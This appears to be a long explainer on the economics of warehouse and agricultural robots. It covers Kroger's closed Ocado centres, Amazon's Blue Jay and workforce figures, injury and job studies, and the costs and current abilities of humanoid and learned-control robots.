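Kroger's online sales had grown by double digits for five quarters in a row, but the online business still lost money, according to WarehouseAutomation.ca's *Why Kroger Is Closing Three of Its Ocado Automated Fulfillment Centers?*. National sales growth does not ensure that each automated warehouse gets enough orders, because each one can serve only the customers in its region.

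Long drives can cancel out the savings from robots. Suppose robots save 30 cents on each of 30 items in an order, or $9. If a van and driver cost $40 an hour and make two deliveries an hour instead of four, each delivery costs $10 more. The order then costs more to supply than one picked by hand at a nearby store.

Kroger moved partly towards that alternative by expanding its partnerships with the delivery companies Instacart and DoorDash, whose workers can collect orders from ordinary shops. Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B* reports that Kroger expected its online profit to rise by about $400 million in 2026. Some of that rise may be an accounting effect, because writing down equipment reduces the costs a company records for it in later years.

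The closures are strong evidence that those three warehouses cost more to run than the alternatives. By 2025 Kroger had already spent the money on the robots and could not get it back by closing. If the warehouses had been cheaper to run than the alternatives, keeping them open would have made sense even if they never repaid the investment. Instead, Kroger paid to leave the arrangement. But Fenyo gives no sign that the robots picked badly, and Kroger kept the other five warehouses open while it monitored them. Chain Store Age reports that Kroger would continue to use automation where demand was denser.

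The robotic warehouses had also employed a lot of people. Total Retail cites a report that closing them would lead to over 1,000 layoffs.

### Blue Jay

Amazon's failure with Blue Jay was smaller and had different causes. Amazon announced the robot in October 2025 in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Blue Jay had several arms and combined three robotic stations into one that could pick, stow and consolidate goods. Amazon was testing it in South Carolina, where it could handle about 75 percent of the types of items the company stores. The company intended it to become a core part of its same-day delivery sites.

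Amazon stopped using its Blue Jay warehouse robot in January 2026, within about three months. Sen (2026), in *Amazon Abandons Blue Jay Warehouse Robot In Less Than Six Months*, summarises a Business Insider report that attributed the decision to high costs, difficulty manufacturing the robot and problems deploying it. In February Amazon added a note to its announcement saying that Blue Jay was no longer in operation. A spokesman described it as a prototype, but TechBriefly's *Amazon shuts down Blue Jay warehouse robotics project after six months* (2026) points out that the original announcement had not made this clear.

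Blue Jay went from concept to production in just over a year, whereas earlier Amazon robots took three years or more. Its engineers credited AI and simulation, which let them try dozens of designs without building each one. This is some evidence that AI will speed up robotics. But the project ended largely because of problems with making and installing the machine, and even a good simulation of a robot arm does not show how much it will cost to manufacture.

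The 75 percent figure is also a poor guide to profit, because Vulcan can handle the same share of items and Amazon kept it. People have to handle the other quarter, and a same-day site has little time to send those items to another part of the building.

Amazon limited the damage from the mistake by testing the robot at one site before ordering more. It is reusing parts of the technology and has continued to invest in robots that move things. In June 2026 it introduced an upgraded mobile robot that responds to spoken or written requests, as part of a €10 billion investment in its European warehouses (BNN Bloomberg, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026).

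### Which other warehouses could make it pay

The table changes one assumption at a time to show how much each of a company's circumstances affects the case for the $10 million installation. The figures are illustrative.

| Circumstances | Items a year needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Ten years of use, saving 30 cents an item | 4.3 million |
| Robots can handle only 75% of the items | 5.8 million |
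| Maintenance costs $500,000 a year | 6.0 million |
| Wages a third lower, so the saving is 20 cents | 6.5 million |
| The lease ends after five years and the equipment is then worthless | 7.7 million |
| All four of these changes | 18.7 million |

The lease matters most here. A company can move workers to a new building at almost no cost, and it can drive wheeled robots there, but much of an installation like Shreveport's consists of storage, conveyors and arms fixed in place. A business that rents its warehouse for five years, or stores goods for a client who might leave, has less time to recover its investment in that equipment.

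Seasonal demand also raises the cost of automation. Suppose orders double every December and stay level for the rest of the year. Equipment large enough for December would run at only 54 percent of capacity over the year. A company could instead buy enough for an ordinary month and hire people for the peak, as Delbridge's strawberry grower does in July. Amazon's 250,000 holiday hires are therefore consistent with heavy investment in robots.

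High staff turnover favours automation, because the employer keeps paying to recruit and train new workers. If it costs $3,000 to replace a worker who stays for 1,000 hours, turnover adds $3 to the cost of each hour of work. Turnover also lets an employer cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If half the staff at Stone Mountain left each year, Amazon could cut 1,200 jobs in a little over seven months by not replacing those who left.

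A company that sells a narrow range of goods can use robots that would fail at Amazon. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) describes a learned control system that sorted items and handled shoeboxes without human intervention in its developer's tests. Shoes vary as much as most products but come in similar boxes, which gives a shoe retailer much of the uniformity that Amazon gets only after packing.

Kroger has announced a new $391 million automated distribution centre in Franklin, Kentucky, according to WarehouseAutomation.ca. Such centres normally send full cases and pallets to stores. Cases are much easier to grip than loose groceries, and stores have to restock every week whether or not anyone nearby orders online.

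## What has happened to warehouse jobs

Employment in American warehouses has grown while robots have spread through them. *Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) cites official figures showing that the industry employed 1.8 million people in 2025, more than three times as many as 20 years earlier. Employers might have hired even more people without robots, so this growth does not rule out displacement. Online shopping has given warehouses far more work to do, and machines have taken over part of it.

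### How online shopping created warehouse work

A warehouse that supplies shops handles goods by the case, and the shopper does the unpaid work of taking a single bottle of shampoo off the shelf and carrying it home. When the shopper orders online, the seller has to pay someone to pick and pack that bottle. The timings in the table are invented, but they illustrate how large the difference can be.

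| How the bottle reaches the customer | Warehouse work per bottle |
|---|---|
| In a case of 24 sent to a shop, with 20 seconds of handling | 0.8 seconds |
| Online, with 36 seconds to walk and pick and 30 to pack | 66 seconds |
| Online, with robots bringing the shelf, 12 seconds to pick and 30 to pack | 42 seconds |

Suppose 2 percent of sales move online and total sales stay the same. Even with robots, the average work per bottle doubles to 1.7 seconds, so the warehouses need twice as many people. Without robots, they would need more than two and a half times as many, so the robots remove over a fifth of the work.

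In this example, bottles handled per hour of work halve, even though robots make every online order quicker to fill. Official figures for output per hour in warehousing are therefore a poor test of how robots affect productivity, unless the figures fully adjust for the extra service in an online order.

Some of the new warehouse jobs also replace jobs in shops. In *Unfulfilled Promises* (2018), Janelle Jones and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute found that warehouse employment rose by about 30 percent in counties where Amazon opened warehouses, but total private employment did not rise measurably. Counting only the warehouse jobs would therefore overstate the benefit to local workers.

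Warehouse employment has fallen slightly since 2022, when the pandemic boom in online orders faded. Employers had hired heavily for that boom, so the small fall since then is only weak evidence that robots are taking jobs.

### Amazon's robots, staff and sales

Amazon's robot fleet grew from about 750,000 in 2023 to more than a million by mid-2025, according to Silicon Canals. It may now be close to 1.5 million, according to *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026). Amazon's workforce grew by only about 5 percent between the end of 2023 and June 2026, to 1,595,000. GeekWire estimates that about 1.2 million of Amazon's employees work in warehouses.

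Amazon reports how fast its sales and its headcount are growing:

| Quarter | Units sold, change in a year | Employees, change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | +11% | +2% |
| October to December 2025 | +12% | +1% |
| January to March 2026 | +15% | +1% |
| April to June 2026 | +17% | +3% |

The last row makes the company look better than it should because of the timing of Prime Day, its big summer sale. The sale fell in the second quarter in most large countries this year, but in the third quarter in 2025 (Amazon, 2026).

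Comparing the last quarters of 2023 and 2025 avoids that problem. Units sold rose by 24 percent over those two years and headcount by about 3 percent, so units per employee rose by about 20 percent. If headcount had grown as fast as units sold, Amazon would have had about 1.9 million employees at the end of 2025, about 320,000 more than it had.

Robots probably account for less than half of the gap between Amazon's sales growth and its headcount growth. In 2025 alone, that gap amounted to about 167,000 jobs worldwide, or about 125,000 in the United States if it is spread evenly across Amazon's staff. Leaked plans show that Amazon's automation team aimed to avoid 160,000 American hires over three years, or about 53,000 a year. Something else explains the rest of the gap, unless the robots far exceeded the team's target.

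The way these figures are counted could explain some of it. Headcount leaves out contractors and temporary staff, so it does not rise when Amazon gives them more work. It also includes office workers, and Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, according to *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025). Without those cuts, headcount might have grown by 2 percent that year instead of 1. Units sold include digital goods such as e-books, which need no warehouse.

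### Two misleading averages

Reports about Amazon's robots often cite a more dramatic figure, the number of packages Amazon ships itself per employee. This rose from about 175 a year in 2015 to about 3,870, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reproduced in *Amazon's Warehouse Robots Will Soon Outnumber Human Employees* (Low, 2025). GeekWire attributes the increase to automation.

Most of the 22-fold increase in packages per employee must have another cause, because at the recent growth rate in units per employee, an increase that large would take more than 30 years. The Journal counted only American packages that Amazon handled all the way to the customer, and divided them by Amazon's worldwide staff. Amazon had about 231,000 employees at the end of 2015, so 175 packages each comes to 40 million, or about one for every three American households. Amazon sold far more than that, but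 UPS and the Postal Service delivered most of it. Amazon has since built its own delivery network, which raises the number of packages per employee even if warehouse workers get no faster.

The average number of employees per Amazon building fell from a peak of 1,000 in 2020 to 670 in 2024, the lowest in 16 years, according to The Washington Times (2025). But Del Rey points out that Amazon has been adding small delivery depots, which need fewer people and so lower the average.

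Suppose a company has 100 warehouses with 2,000 workers each and 100 depots with 200 each, an average of 1,100 per building. If it opens 200 more depots of the same size, the average falls to 650, even though the company has added 40,000 jobs and replaced no one with robots. A useful comparison would average only buildings of the same type and age that handle the same number of orders.

### Record hiring for Christmas

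Amazon plans to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States for the 2026 holidays, up from 250,000 a year earlier (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers* (Hale, 2026) calls this a record. In 2014, when Amazon was starting to use robots widely, it hired 80,000.

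That year Dave Clark, who then ran Amazon's operations, expected robots to cut its warehouses' operating costs by about 20 percent. He also expected hiring to continue, because the company was growing and robots could not shelve goods, pack them or spot damage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Amazon warehouse, robots outnumber humans 2 to 1*. Amazon did keep hiring, and its workforce has since grown tenfold. However, the Vulcan robot can now shelve goods almost as fast as a person.

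The 20 percent rise in seasonal hiring is larger than the recent growth in sales, so robots have not removed the need for extra people in December. But seasonal hiring can stay high while permanent jobs disappear. Suppose a warehouse needs 1,000 people in an ordinary month and 1,250 in December. It then installs robots that do the work of 200 people all year round. The permanent staff falls to 800, but the warehouse still hires 250 people for December because the robots have no spare capacity.

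The number of hires also leaves out how long people stay. If seasonal workers leave sooner than they used to, Amazon has to hire more of them to get the same hours of work. Hours worked per item sold, including those of temporary staff, would be a better measure of displacement.

### A growing warehouse full of robots

Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, opened in 2023 with about 1,000 employees and now has more than 3,000, working with hundreds of robots, according to *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026), which summarises a visit by Business Insider. Amazon attributes the hiring to higher demand, so the growth may not be strong evidence against displacement.

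New warehouses usually open with a small staff and hire more people as they fill with goods, so the number of staff at opening is a poor baseline. If Amazon's estimate of a 25 percent productivity gain at its newer warehouses holds for Tracy, a warehouse of an older design would need about 3,750 people to do the same work. Although Tracy's staff tripled, it would then have needed about 750 more people without the robots.

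Some of the lost jobs were in sorting. Mohammed Khan, a senior manager at Tracy, estimates that a single Robin arm, which lifts parcels off a conveyor, does the work of two to seven people. Another Amazon building, in Delaware, has about two dozen sorting arms. They can process 150 percent more packages than people, partly because they work around the clock, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*. If that means each arm does the work of two and a half people, they replace about 60 sorters. Some employees who used to lift parcels now keep the robots running.

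Amazon also points out that the newer warehouses have about 30 percent more skilled jobs, in areas such as engineering and maintenance. A 30 percent increase adds few jobs if there were few to begin with. Suppose an older warehouse employs 1,000 people, 100 of them in skilled jobs. A new one that is 25 percent more productive needs 800 for the same volume. If 130 of them have skilled jobs, the company has created 30 skilled jobs and removed 230 others.

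The new jobs can be much better. Neisha Cruz picked goods for five years at an Amazon warehouse in Connecticut before training to oversee robots. She now monitors them from an office in Arizona, for about two and a half times her starting pay, according to Low. But she watches robots in buildings across the country, so a few people like her can serve many warehouses. Amazon has trained more than 700,000 workers for better-paid roles, some involving robots, but that figure does not show how many got those roles.

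Amazon staff differ on whether robots will reduce warehouse jobs. Del Rey asked Tye Brady, chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer once robots like Vulcan do more of the work. "Not less," Brady replied. He expects robots to bring in more orders, and more orders to produce more errors and odd cases for people to handle. But when a reporter asked Khan whether robots would replace warehouse jobs, including his own, he could not predict it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026).

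Brady's claim holds only if orders grow at least as fast as output per worker. No one outside Amazon can check this at Tracy, because the company has not published how many orders the building handles. The older warehouse at Stone Mountain, where the leaked plans projected up to 1,200 fewer workers, would be a better test, because its staffing and order volume before the robots arrived provide a baseline.

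### Job cuts at UPS

UPS reported in October 2025 that it had cut about 48,000 jobs that year, 34,000 of them in operations and 14,000 in management, and had closed 93 buildings. It was also moving more of its parcels through automated sorting centres.

But UPS had also chosen to carry less than half as many parcels for Amazon, its largest customer, because many of them earned it little money. With fewer parcels, UPS would need fewer drivers and sorters even without machines. It is hard to separate the two causes without knowing how the hours of work per parcel changed. Del Rey also warns against blaming AI for most of the recent cuts at UPS and other large companies.

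Some of the work may have moved from one company to another. When Amazon delivers a parcel that UPS used to carry, UPS loses work and Amazon or its contractors gain it. Studying only one of the two companies would exaggerate either the losses or the gains.

### Fewer serious injuries, more minor ones

Robots also change the jobs that remain. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared injuries at warehouses with and without robots. The robotic warehouses had 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more non-severe ones.

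Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, made people miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no time off, according to *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, from George Mason University, Greenwood's employer.

Both results make sense if robots take over the dangerous work and speed up the rest. Machines lift the heavy loads and bring the shelves to the picker. A picker who used to walk between shelves now stands in one place and repeats the same few movements, with a new shelf arriving as soon as the last one leaves.

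Burtch and colleagues found evidence that the pace of work may contribute to injuries. The increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when warehouses are busiest. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but in some cases had to pick two to three times as many items an hour as those at other sites.

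The seasonal pattern is the better evidence, because the workload changes between October and December while the robots stay the same. It is not conclusive, since a busy warehouse also has more new recruits and longer shifts, which could cause more injuries where the work is already repetitive.

Whether robots raise the total number of injuries depends on how common each kind was before. Suppose 100 workers at a traditional site have four severe and four non-severe injuries a year. Applying the two percentages gives 2.4 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries per 100 workers at a robotic site, so the total rises from 8 to about 9.5. If the robotic site is also 25 percent more productive, it needs only 80 workers to fill the same number of orders, and it has about 5 percent fewer injuries overall even though each worker is more likely to be hurt.

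Part of the change could also come from the jobs that sites give injured workers. Someone with a bad back may have to stay at home if every job involves lifting, but could do a seated job at a robotic site. The same injury would then count as non-severe. In the example, this could explain at most 1.6 of the 3.1 extra non-severe injuries, since only 1.6 severe injuries disappeared. Robotic warehouses may also differ from traditional ones in age, size and the goods they handle.

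In an earlier investigation, the news organisation Reveal examined records from 28 Amazon warehouses and found that the rate of serious injuries at Tracy nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived, according to Fortune (2019). This was before the current building there opened. The increase does not show that robots made severe injuries more common, because Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to either time off or restricted duties, two categories that Burtch and colleagues separate. A large rise in strains could have pushed the combined rate up even if broken bones became rarer. Robots are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Tracy was a single site and its increase was far larger than the difference Burtch and colleagues found.

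Reveal found that the serious injury rate across the 28 warehouses was more than double the industry average. Amazon objected that it records even small injuries more thoroughly than its rivals do. That is a fair objection to comparing companies, but it would not explain a rise in the injury rate at one Amazon warehouse unless record-keeping there changed too.

Amazon now reports that its rate of recordable injuries has fallen by 43 percent in six years, according to Koetsier. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show whether the difference in injury rates between robotic and traditional warehouses has changed.

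### What workers think of the robots

Kowalski asked whether robots make warehouse jobs better in other ways. The study surveyed more than 1,500 hourly workers at 16 warehouses belonging to one American retailer. Some sites used robots that work alongside people, some used conveyors, and at others workers pulled carts by hand.

People at the robotic sites were less satisfied than those who worked with carts. They had less say in how they did their work, used fewer skills and got less support from supervisors and colleagues. They also felt less secure in their jobs and were more likely to want to leave. People at the conveyor sites gave similar answers.

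The comparison is useful because everyone did the same work for the same employer, which rules out many other explanations. But the retailer did not assign the technologies at random. If it put robots in its largest and busiest warehouses, workers there might have been unhappier even without the robots. The study is also less precise than its sample of 1,500 people suggests, because the technology varies only between 16 sites.

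Other research Kowalski cites suggests how robots could have this effect. Berkers and colleagues studied eight warehouses and found that the robots determined where and how fast people worked, and that the workers' tasks became simpler and more monotonous. Delfanti found that Amazon workers had gone from walking too much to being confined to one spot.

Amazon gives a much more positive account. Ofori Agboka, one of its senior personnel executives, describes employees who work near its newest robots as "excited and energized", according to Koetsier. Some may well be, particularly those who no longer haul heavy carts. But an executive responsible for recruitment has a reason to emphasize the happy workers, so an anonymous survey is a better source on how most workers feel.

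If robots make workers dissatisfied and more likely to quit, the extra turnover strengthens the case for buying more robots. A warehouse could avoid this by rotating people between tasks or setting slower targets, but slower targets would reduce the savings from the robots.

### What factory robots did to jobs

Most of the economic research on robots and employment concerns factories, and its results conflict. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo produced the best-known estimate in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They compared local areas of the United States that were more and less exposed to robots between 1990 and 2007, such as areas with many car plants and areas with many restaurants. To separate the effect of robots from other changes in American industry, they used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share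 of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.42 percent.

Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues used a similar method for Germany in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) and found no effect on total employment. Robots reduced the number of factory jobs, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Robots did not make existing factory workers more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to different work at the same employer. The whole loss of factory jobs came from hiring fewer young people, a form of avoided hiring similar to Amazon's plan for Stone Mountain.

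Studies of individual companies often find that robots create jobs. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch and colleagues, found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased their employment by about 10 percent on average, while companies that did not adopt them lost jobs. *Competing with Robots* (2020), by Acemoglu and colleagues, found a similar pattern in France, where adopters grew at the expense of their competitors and total employment in the industry fell.

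These results are compatible. Suppose a company with 1,000 workers buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 1,100, while its competitors lose customers and shrink from 4,000 workers to 3,800. A study of the company would find that robots created 100 jobs, but a study of the whole industry would find a net loss of 100. Amazon's hiring record likewise leaves out any jobs lost at competing retailers and delivery companies.

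Differences between countries are harder to explain with arithmetic. Kowalski reviews research suggesting that the effects of robots vary by industry, occupation and technology, and depend even more on institutions. Strong unions and works councils, which are common in German factories but rare in American warehouses, give employers a reason to retrain people instead of dismissing them.

The effect of robots on jobs may also change over time. *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* (Jong Hyun Chung and Yong Suk Lee, 2023) studied American local areas from 2005 to 2016 and found that robots reduced employment in the early years but that the effect later turned positive. An estimate from the 1990s may therefore be a poor guide even to today's factories.

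The figure of 3.3 jobs lost per robot is a poor guide to warehouses. The data behind these studies cover industrial robots, mostly the large arms that weld, paint and assemble. They leave out the small wheeled machines that make up most of Amazon's fleet. If each of Amazon's million robots had destroyed 3.3 jobs, 3.3 million jobs would have gone, more than twice the company's workforce.

Demand also differs between car making and warehousing. People buy few extra cars when robots make them slightly cheaper, but online orders have grown fast enough to absorb most of the labour that warehouse robots save. At Amazon, units per employee have been rising by about 10 percent a year and sales by slightly more, so headcount has risen slightly. If sales growth slowed to 5 percent and productivity kept rising at the same rate, Amazon would need about 70,000 fewer people each year. Its staff turnover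 is high enough that it could probably make those cuts without laying anyone off.

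## Whether general-purpose robots would change the sums

The grower who buys an apple-picking robot has about 900 hours a year in which to earn back its price, and the maker can recover its development costs only from apple growers. A general-purpose robot could pick apples in September, carry bins in a warehouse before Christmas and prune trees in February. That would spread both costs over far more work, provided the robot did each job well enough for someone to pay for it.

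A company has to sell many robots to spread out its development costs. Tortuga spent about $333,000 for each of its harvesting robots. Agility Robotics, which makes a two-legged humanoid called Digit, has raised $395.8 million since 2015, according to an investor's analysis of its filings (Sankar, 2026, *Agility Robotics*). If Agility has 7,000 robots at work in 2030, as it plans, the money it has raised comes to about $57,000 per robot.

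### The effect of working all year

Agility is preparing to list on the stock market, so it has had to publish its prices. A customer can rent the next version of Digit for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 set-up fee (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Buying one costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for set-up and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. The company assumes a robot lasts five years.

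The table shows these prices as a cost per hour of robot work, with the set-up fee spread over five years and 5 percent interest charged on a purchase.

| Use | Hours a year | Renting | Buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 90-day harvest | 900 | $119 | $96 |
| One shift | 2,000 | $54 | $43 |
| More than 16 hours a day, all year | 6,000 | $18 | $14 |

Sankar puts the full cost of an American warehouse worker at $24 to $28 an hour and calculates that a rented Digit costs the same if it runs about 330 hours a month, or two shifts. The costs match only if the robot works as fast as a person. At half the speed, even a rented robot running 6,000 hours a year costs $36 for each hour of human work it replaces.

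The robot would appeal to a fruit grower because it could be shared. If it spent 900 of its 6,000 hours a year picking, the harvest would have to cover only about $13,000 of the $87,000 annual cost of owning it.

But moving a robot between employers adds to its cost. If it changed sites twice a year and each move cost another $20,000 for set-up, the hourly cost at 6,000 hours of work a year would rise from $14 to $21. A large warehouse can avoid most of that increase by giving the robot several jobs in one building. Most humanoids also run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, so one that works 16 hours a day needs at least four charges or battery swaps.

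The lowest published costs assume very heavy use. Live in the Future's *A U.S. Factory Worker Costs $48.27 an Hour* (2026), an anonymous blog post, puts the cost of a $100,000 robot at $5.11 an hour if it runs 7,700 hours a year. With the same annual costs and a 900-hour season, that robot would cost about $44 an hour.

### How a robot learns a job from recordings

Reprogramming a robot for a new job saves money only if the new software is cheap to produce. Most fruit-picking robots use separate programs to find the fruit and to move the arm, and engineers often have to retune these programs for each farm. Learned control replaces them with one model that turns camera images into movements.

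In *HarvestFlex*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to pick strawberries in a commercial greenhouse in Beijing. They started from existing vision-language-action models. Developers build these by taking a model that already connects pictures with text and training it on recordings of robots at work, so that it can also produce movements.

An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset then steered the strawberry robot through 491 picking attempts, which took 3.71 hours. The researchers kept the failed attempts and the recoveries so that the model would have examples of what to do after a mistake. Training penalised the model at every moment for how far its arm movement was from the operator's, and separately for setting the gripper's air pump wrongly. Repeated small adjustments to the model reduced the total penalty.

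To pick by itself, the robot feeds the model images from three cameras, the arm's position and a written instruction to pick all the ripe strawberries. The arm needs a new command 30 times a second, but the model can take several tenths of a second to respond. The model therefore produces a short sequence of movements at a time and computes the next while the arm carries out the current one.

Recordings of people steering robots are slow to collect, so some developers start with ordinary video, which is plentiful. The model in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) learns how scenes change as well as how to move. After 20 demonstrations of each task, it did better on everyday jobs than π0.5, a leading vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence.

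Figure, an American humanoid maker, is paying people a billion dollars over a year to film themselves doing chores. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that Figure's robots' success at chores rose sixfold. That could mean a rise from 5 to 30 percent or from 15 to 90, and only the second would interest an employer. The improvement is still some evidence against Brooks's view that video leaves out too much of what hands do.

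Broad training seems to help even a robot that will do only one job. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute comparison with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. In nearly every case, models trained broadly and then adapted to a task matched or beat models trained only for that task.

### What the models can do in late 2026

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), the most careful comparison with people, tested four publicly available models on a simple version of warehouse picking. The task was to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another with a robot arm. People did the same task by steering the arm remotely.

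The best model took about seven times as long per item as the people did. This average counts an item lost for good as four minutes, so it reflects failures as well as slow movement. A person picking with bare hands would be faster still, but here the people and the models used the same arm, so the gap comes from the control rather than the machine. This supports Binder's argument that hardware is not what holds robots back.

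*Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a talk page about the same benchmark, puts the best model at 5 percent of human throughput, possibly because it uses a faster human standard. The arm ran for about four minutes between human assists. If each assist took 30 seconds, one person could keep about eight arms running. Together they would do 40 percent of one person's work, so an employer would do better to have the supervisor pick the items.

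Companies that develop a model for one job get better results than that. Rivière and Denain report that a Figure humanoid sorted parcels in an hour-long uncut video with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent, at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. They also found that Physical Intelligence's models can fold laundry and tidy up in homes they were not trained in, which is rare evidence of skills carrying over to new places.

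Robots are still unreliable at other simple tasks. In *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026), researchers trained a basic model on 203 demonstrations of four jobs, including taking objects out of a basket and rearranging cups. It earned 50 to 78 percent of the available points, depending on the job.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reviews research which found that these models usually handle new lighting or backgrounds better than a new camera angle or different starting positions. This favours warehouses, where an employer can bolt the camera in place and present every bin in the same position. In an orchard, the robot stops at a different tree each time, and the camera angle changes slightly.

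### How many humanoids are at work

The market researcher IDC estimates that robot makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and that Chinese companies built about 95 percent of them (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). About 70 percent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30 percent, or roughly 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, up from 16 percent in 2025.

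TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower total of 19,100 but says more than 70 percent went to industrial and commercial uses. That share might include robots that greet visitors at exhibitions, so IDC's 30 percent is probably the better guide to the share doing work that a person would otherwise be paid for.

The average price was about $29,600, far below Digit's, but many of the cheaper machines could not do Digit's job. McKinsey notes that Unitree's humanoids priced under $10,000 can carry almost nothing. It puts the cost of prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000 and says that humanoids would be competitive with human labour in most industries at $20,000 to $50,000.

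| Robot and site | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, GXO warehouse, Georgia | Moving totes (plastic bins) | More than 100,000 totes |
| Digit, Schaeffler car-parts plants | Moving totes | About 25,000 totes, 98% accuracy |
| Figure 02, BMW plant, South Carolina | Loading sheet-metal parts | More than 90,000 parts in 11 months |
| Aitu, Chinese clothing factories | Separating pieces of cloth | 97% success with one type of fabric |
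| PIABOT G2, Chinese car-parts line | Cutting threads in seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds, against a worker's 18 |

### What employers have got for their money

Most of the results in the table come from the robots' makers. BMW, which has tried Figure's robots for more than one task, is less enthusiastic. Ulrich Wieland, a logistics executive there, said the humanoids are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Live in the Future puts the earlier trial's running time at 1,250 hours, which would mean about one part every 50 seconds.

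Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours at nine sites, about what 11 full-time workers would do in three years. Agility's 2025 sales were $1.8 million, and Sankar found that nearly two-thirds came from parties with ties to the company, mainly one of its investors. Rentals, trials, training and support together brought in $213,349, equal to 25 months' rent for a single robot. Employers pay about $500,000 to try Digit in their own buildings, according to Sellers. An Agility spokesperson told GeekWire that Agility has completed several trials with Amazon, another investor, and looks forward to working with it again once the next model is out.

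Chinese manufacturers plan larger deployments. The carmaker BYD intends to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids into its plants in 2026, and the sewing-machine company Jack Technology has finalised an order for 2,000 to work in clothing factories, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). According to the same article, robots at a Zeekr car factory went back to the laboratory for adjustment after training on the factory floor.

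A robot can have a high success rate and still be much less productive than a person. Aitu's sewing robot has a 97 percent success rate, but the company's chief executive told 潮新闻 that it works at only 20 to 30 percent of a person's efficiency. A reporter watched it take ten seconds to put a piece of cloth on a table.

*China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Aitu nevertheless estimates the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. A rough check suggests the robot would have to be very cheap. Working 6,000 hours a year at a quarter of human efficiency, it would replace 1,500 hours of human work. Chinese factory labour costs about $5 an hour, so the robot would save $7,500 a year and could cost no more than about $11,000 to pay for itself in 18 months. At the average humanoid price of $29,600, payback would take about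 four years.

The best evidence that general-purpose robots can work quickly and reliably is a trial of the PIABOT robot at an electronics manufacturer. It completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker. If that run was typical, the true error rate is probably below about 0.13 percent. But these were repetitive tasks at a fixed station, which conventional automation also does well.

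### Wheels, legs and machines for one job

Bain, a consultancy, favours humanoids because they fit into existing workplaces and can do many jobs. It expects robots to rival or beat the cost of human labour in a wide range of physical tasks within five years, but advises most companies that it is too soon to spend much on them.

Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, has called humanoids a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", according to Carscoops. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. A factory floor is flat, so wheels can do the same job without the motors and energy a legged robot needs to balance. The research firm Gartner expects wheeled, purpose-built robots to outperform humanoids in busy warehouses for now. It predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in production use in factories and supply chains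 through 2028, Sellers reports.

Digit already has competition for its main job, handling totes. Amazon plans to install STARK, another robotic system for this work, at 15 European sites by 2027, according to Tucson Post's *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands*.

A specialised machine can be a better buy than a general-purpose robot even if it is expensive. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 and appears to work faster than people, according to Rivière and Denain. At a price of $400,000 spread over five years, its capital cost is about $92,000 a year, close to the full annual cost of owning a Digit. A warehouse that receives containers every day would get more from Stretch than from a slower robot that could do several jobs.

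A specialised machine is therefore hard to beat when one task can keep it busy all year. General-purpose robots have their biggest advantage in places like fruit farms, where no single task lasts that long, but these farms also have the most variation for learned control to handle.

A robot can have general-purpose software without a general-purpose body. Amazon's Proteus, a low wheeled robot at 25 American sites, can work only at the loading dock. The version due in Europe in the first half of 2027 will move throughout the warehouse and work out its own route and priorities from spoken instructions. Such a robot benefits from advances in AI without the expense of legs or hands.

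### Learned control in a strawberry greenhouse

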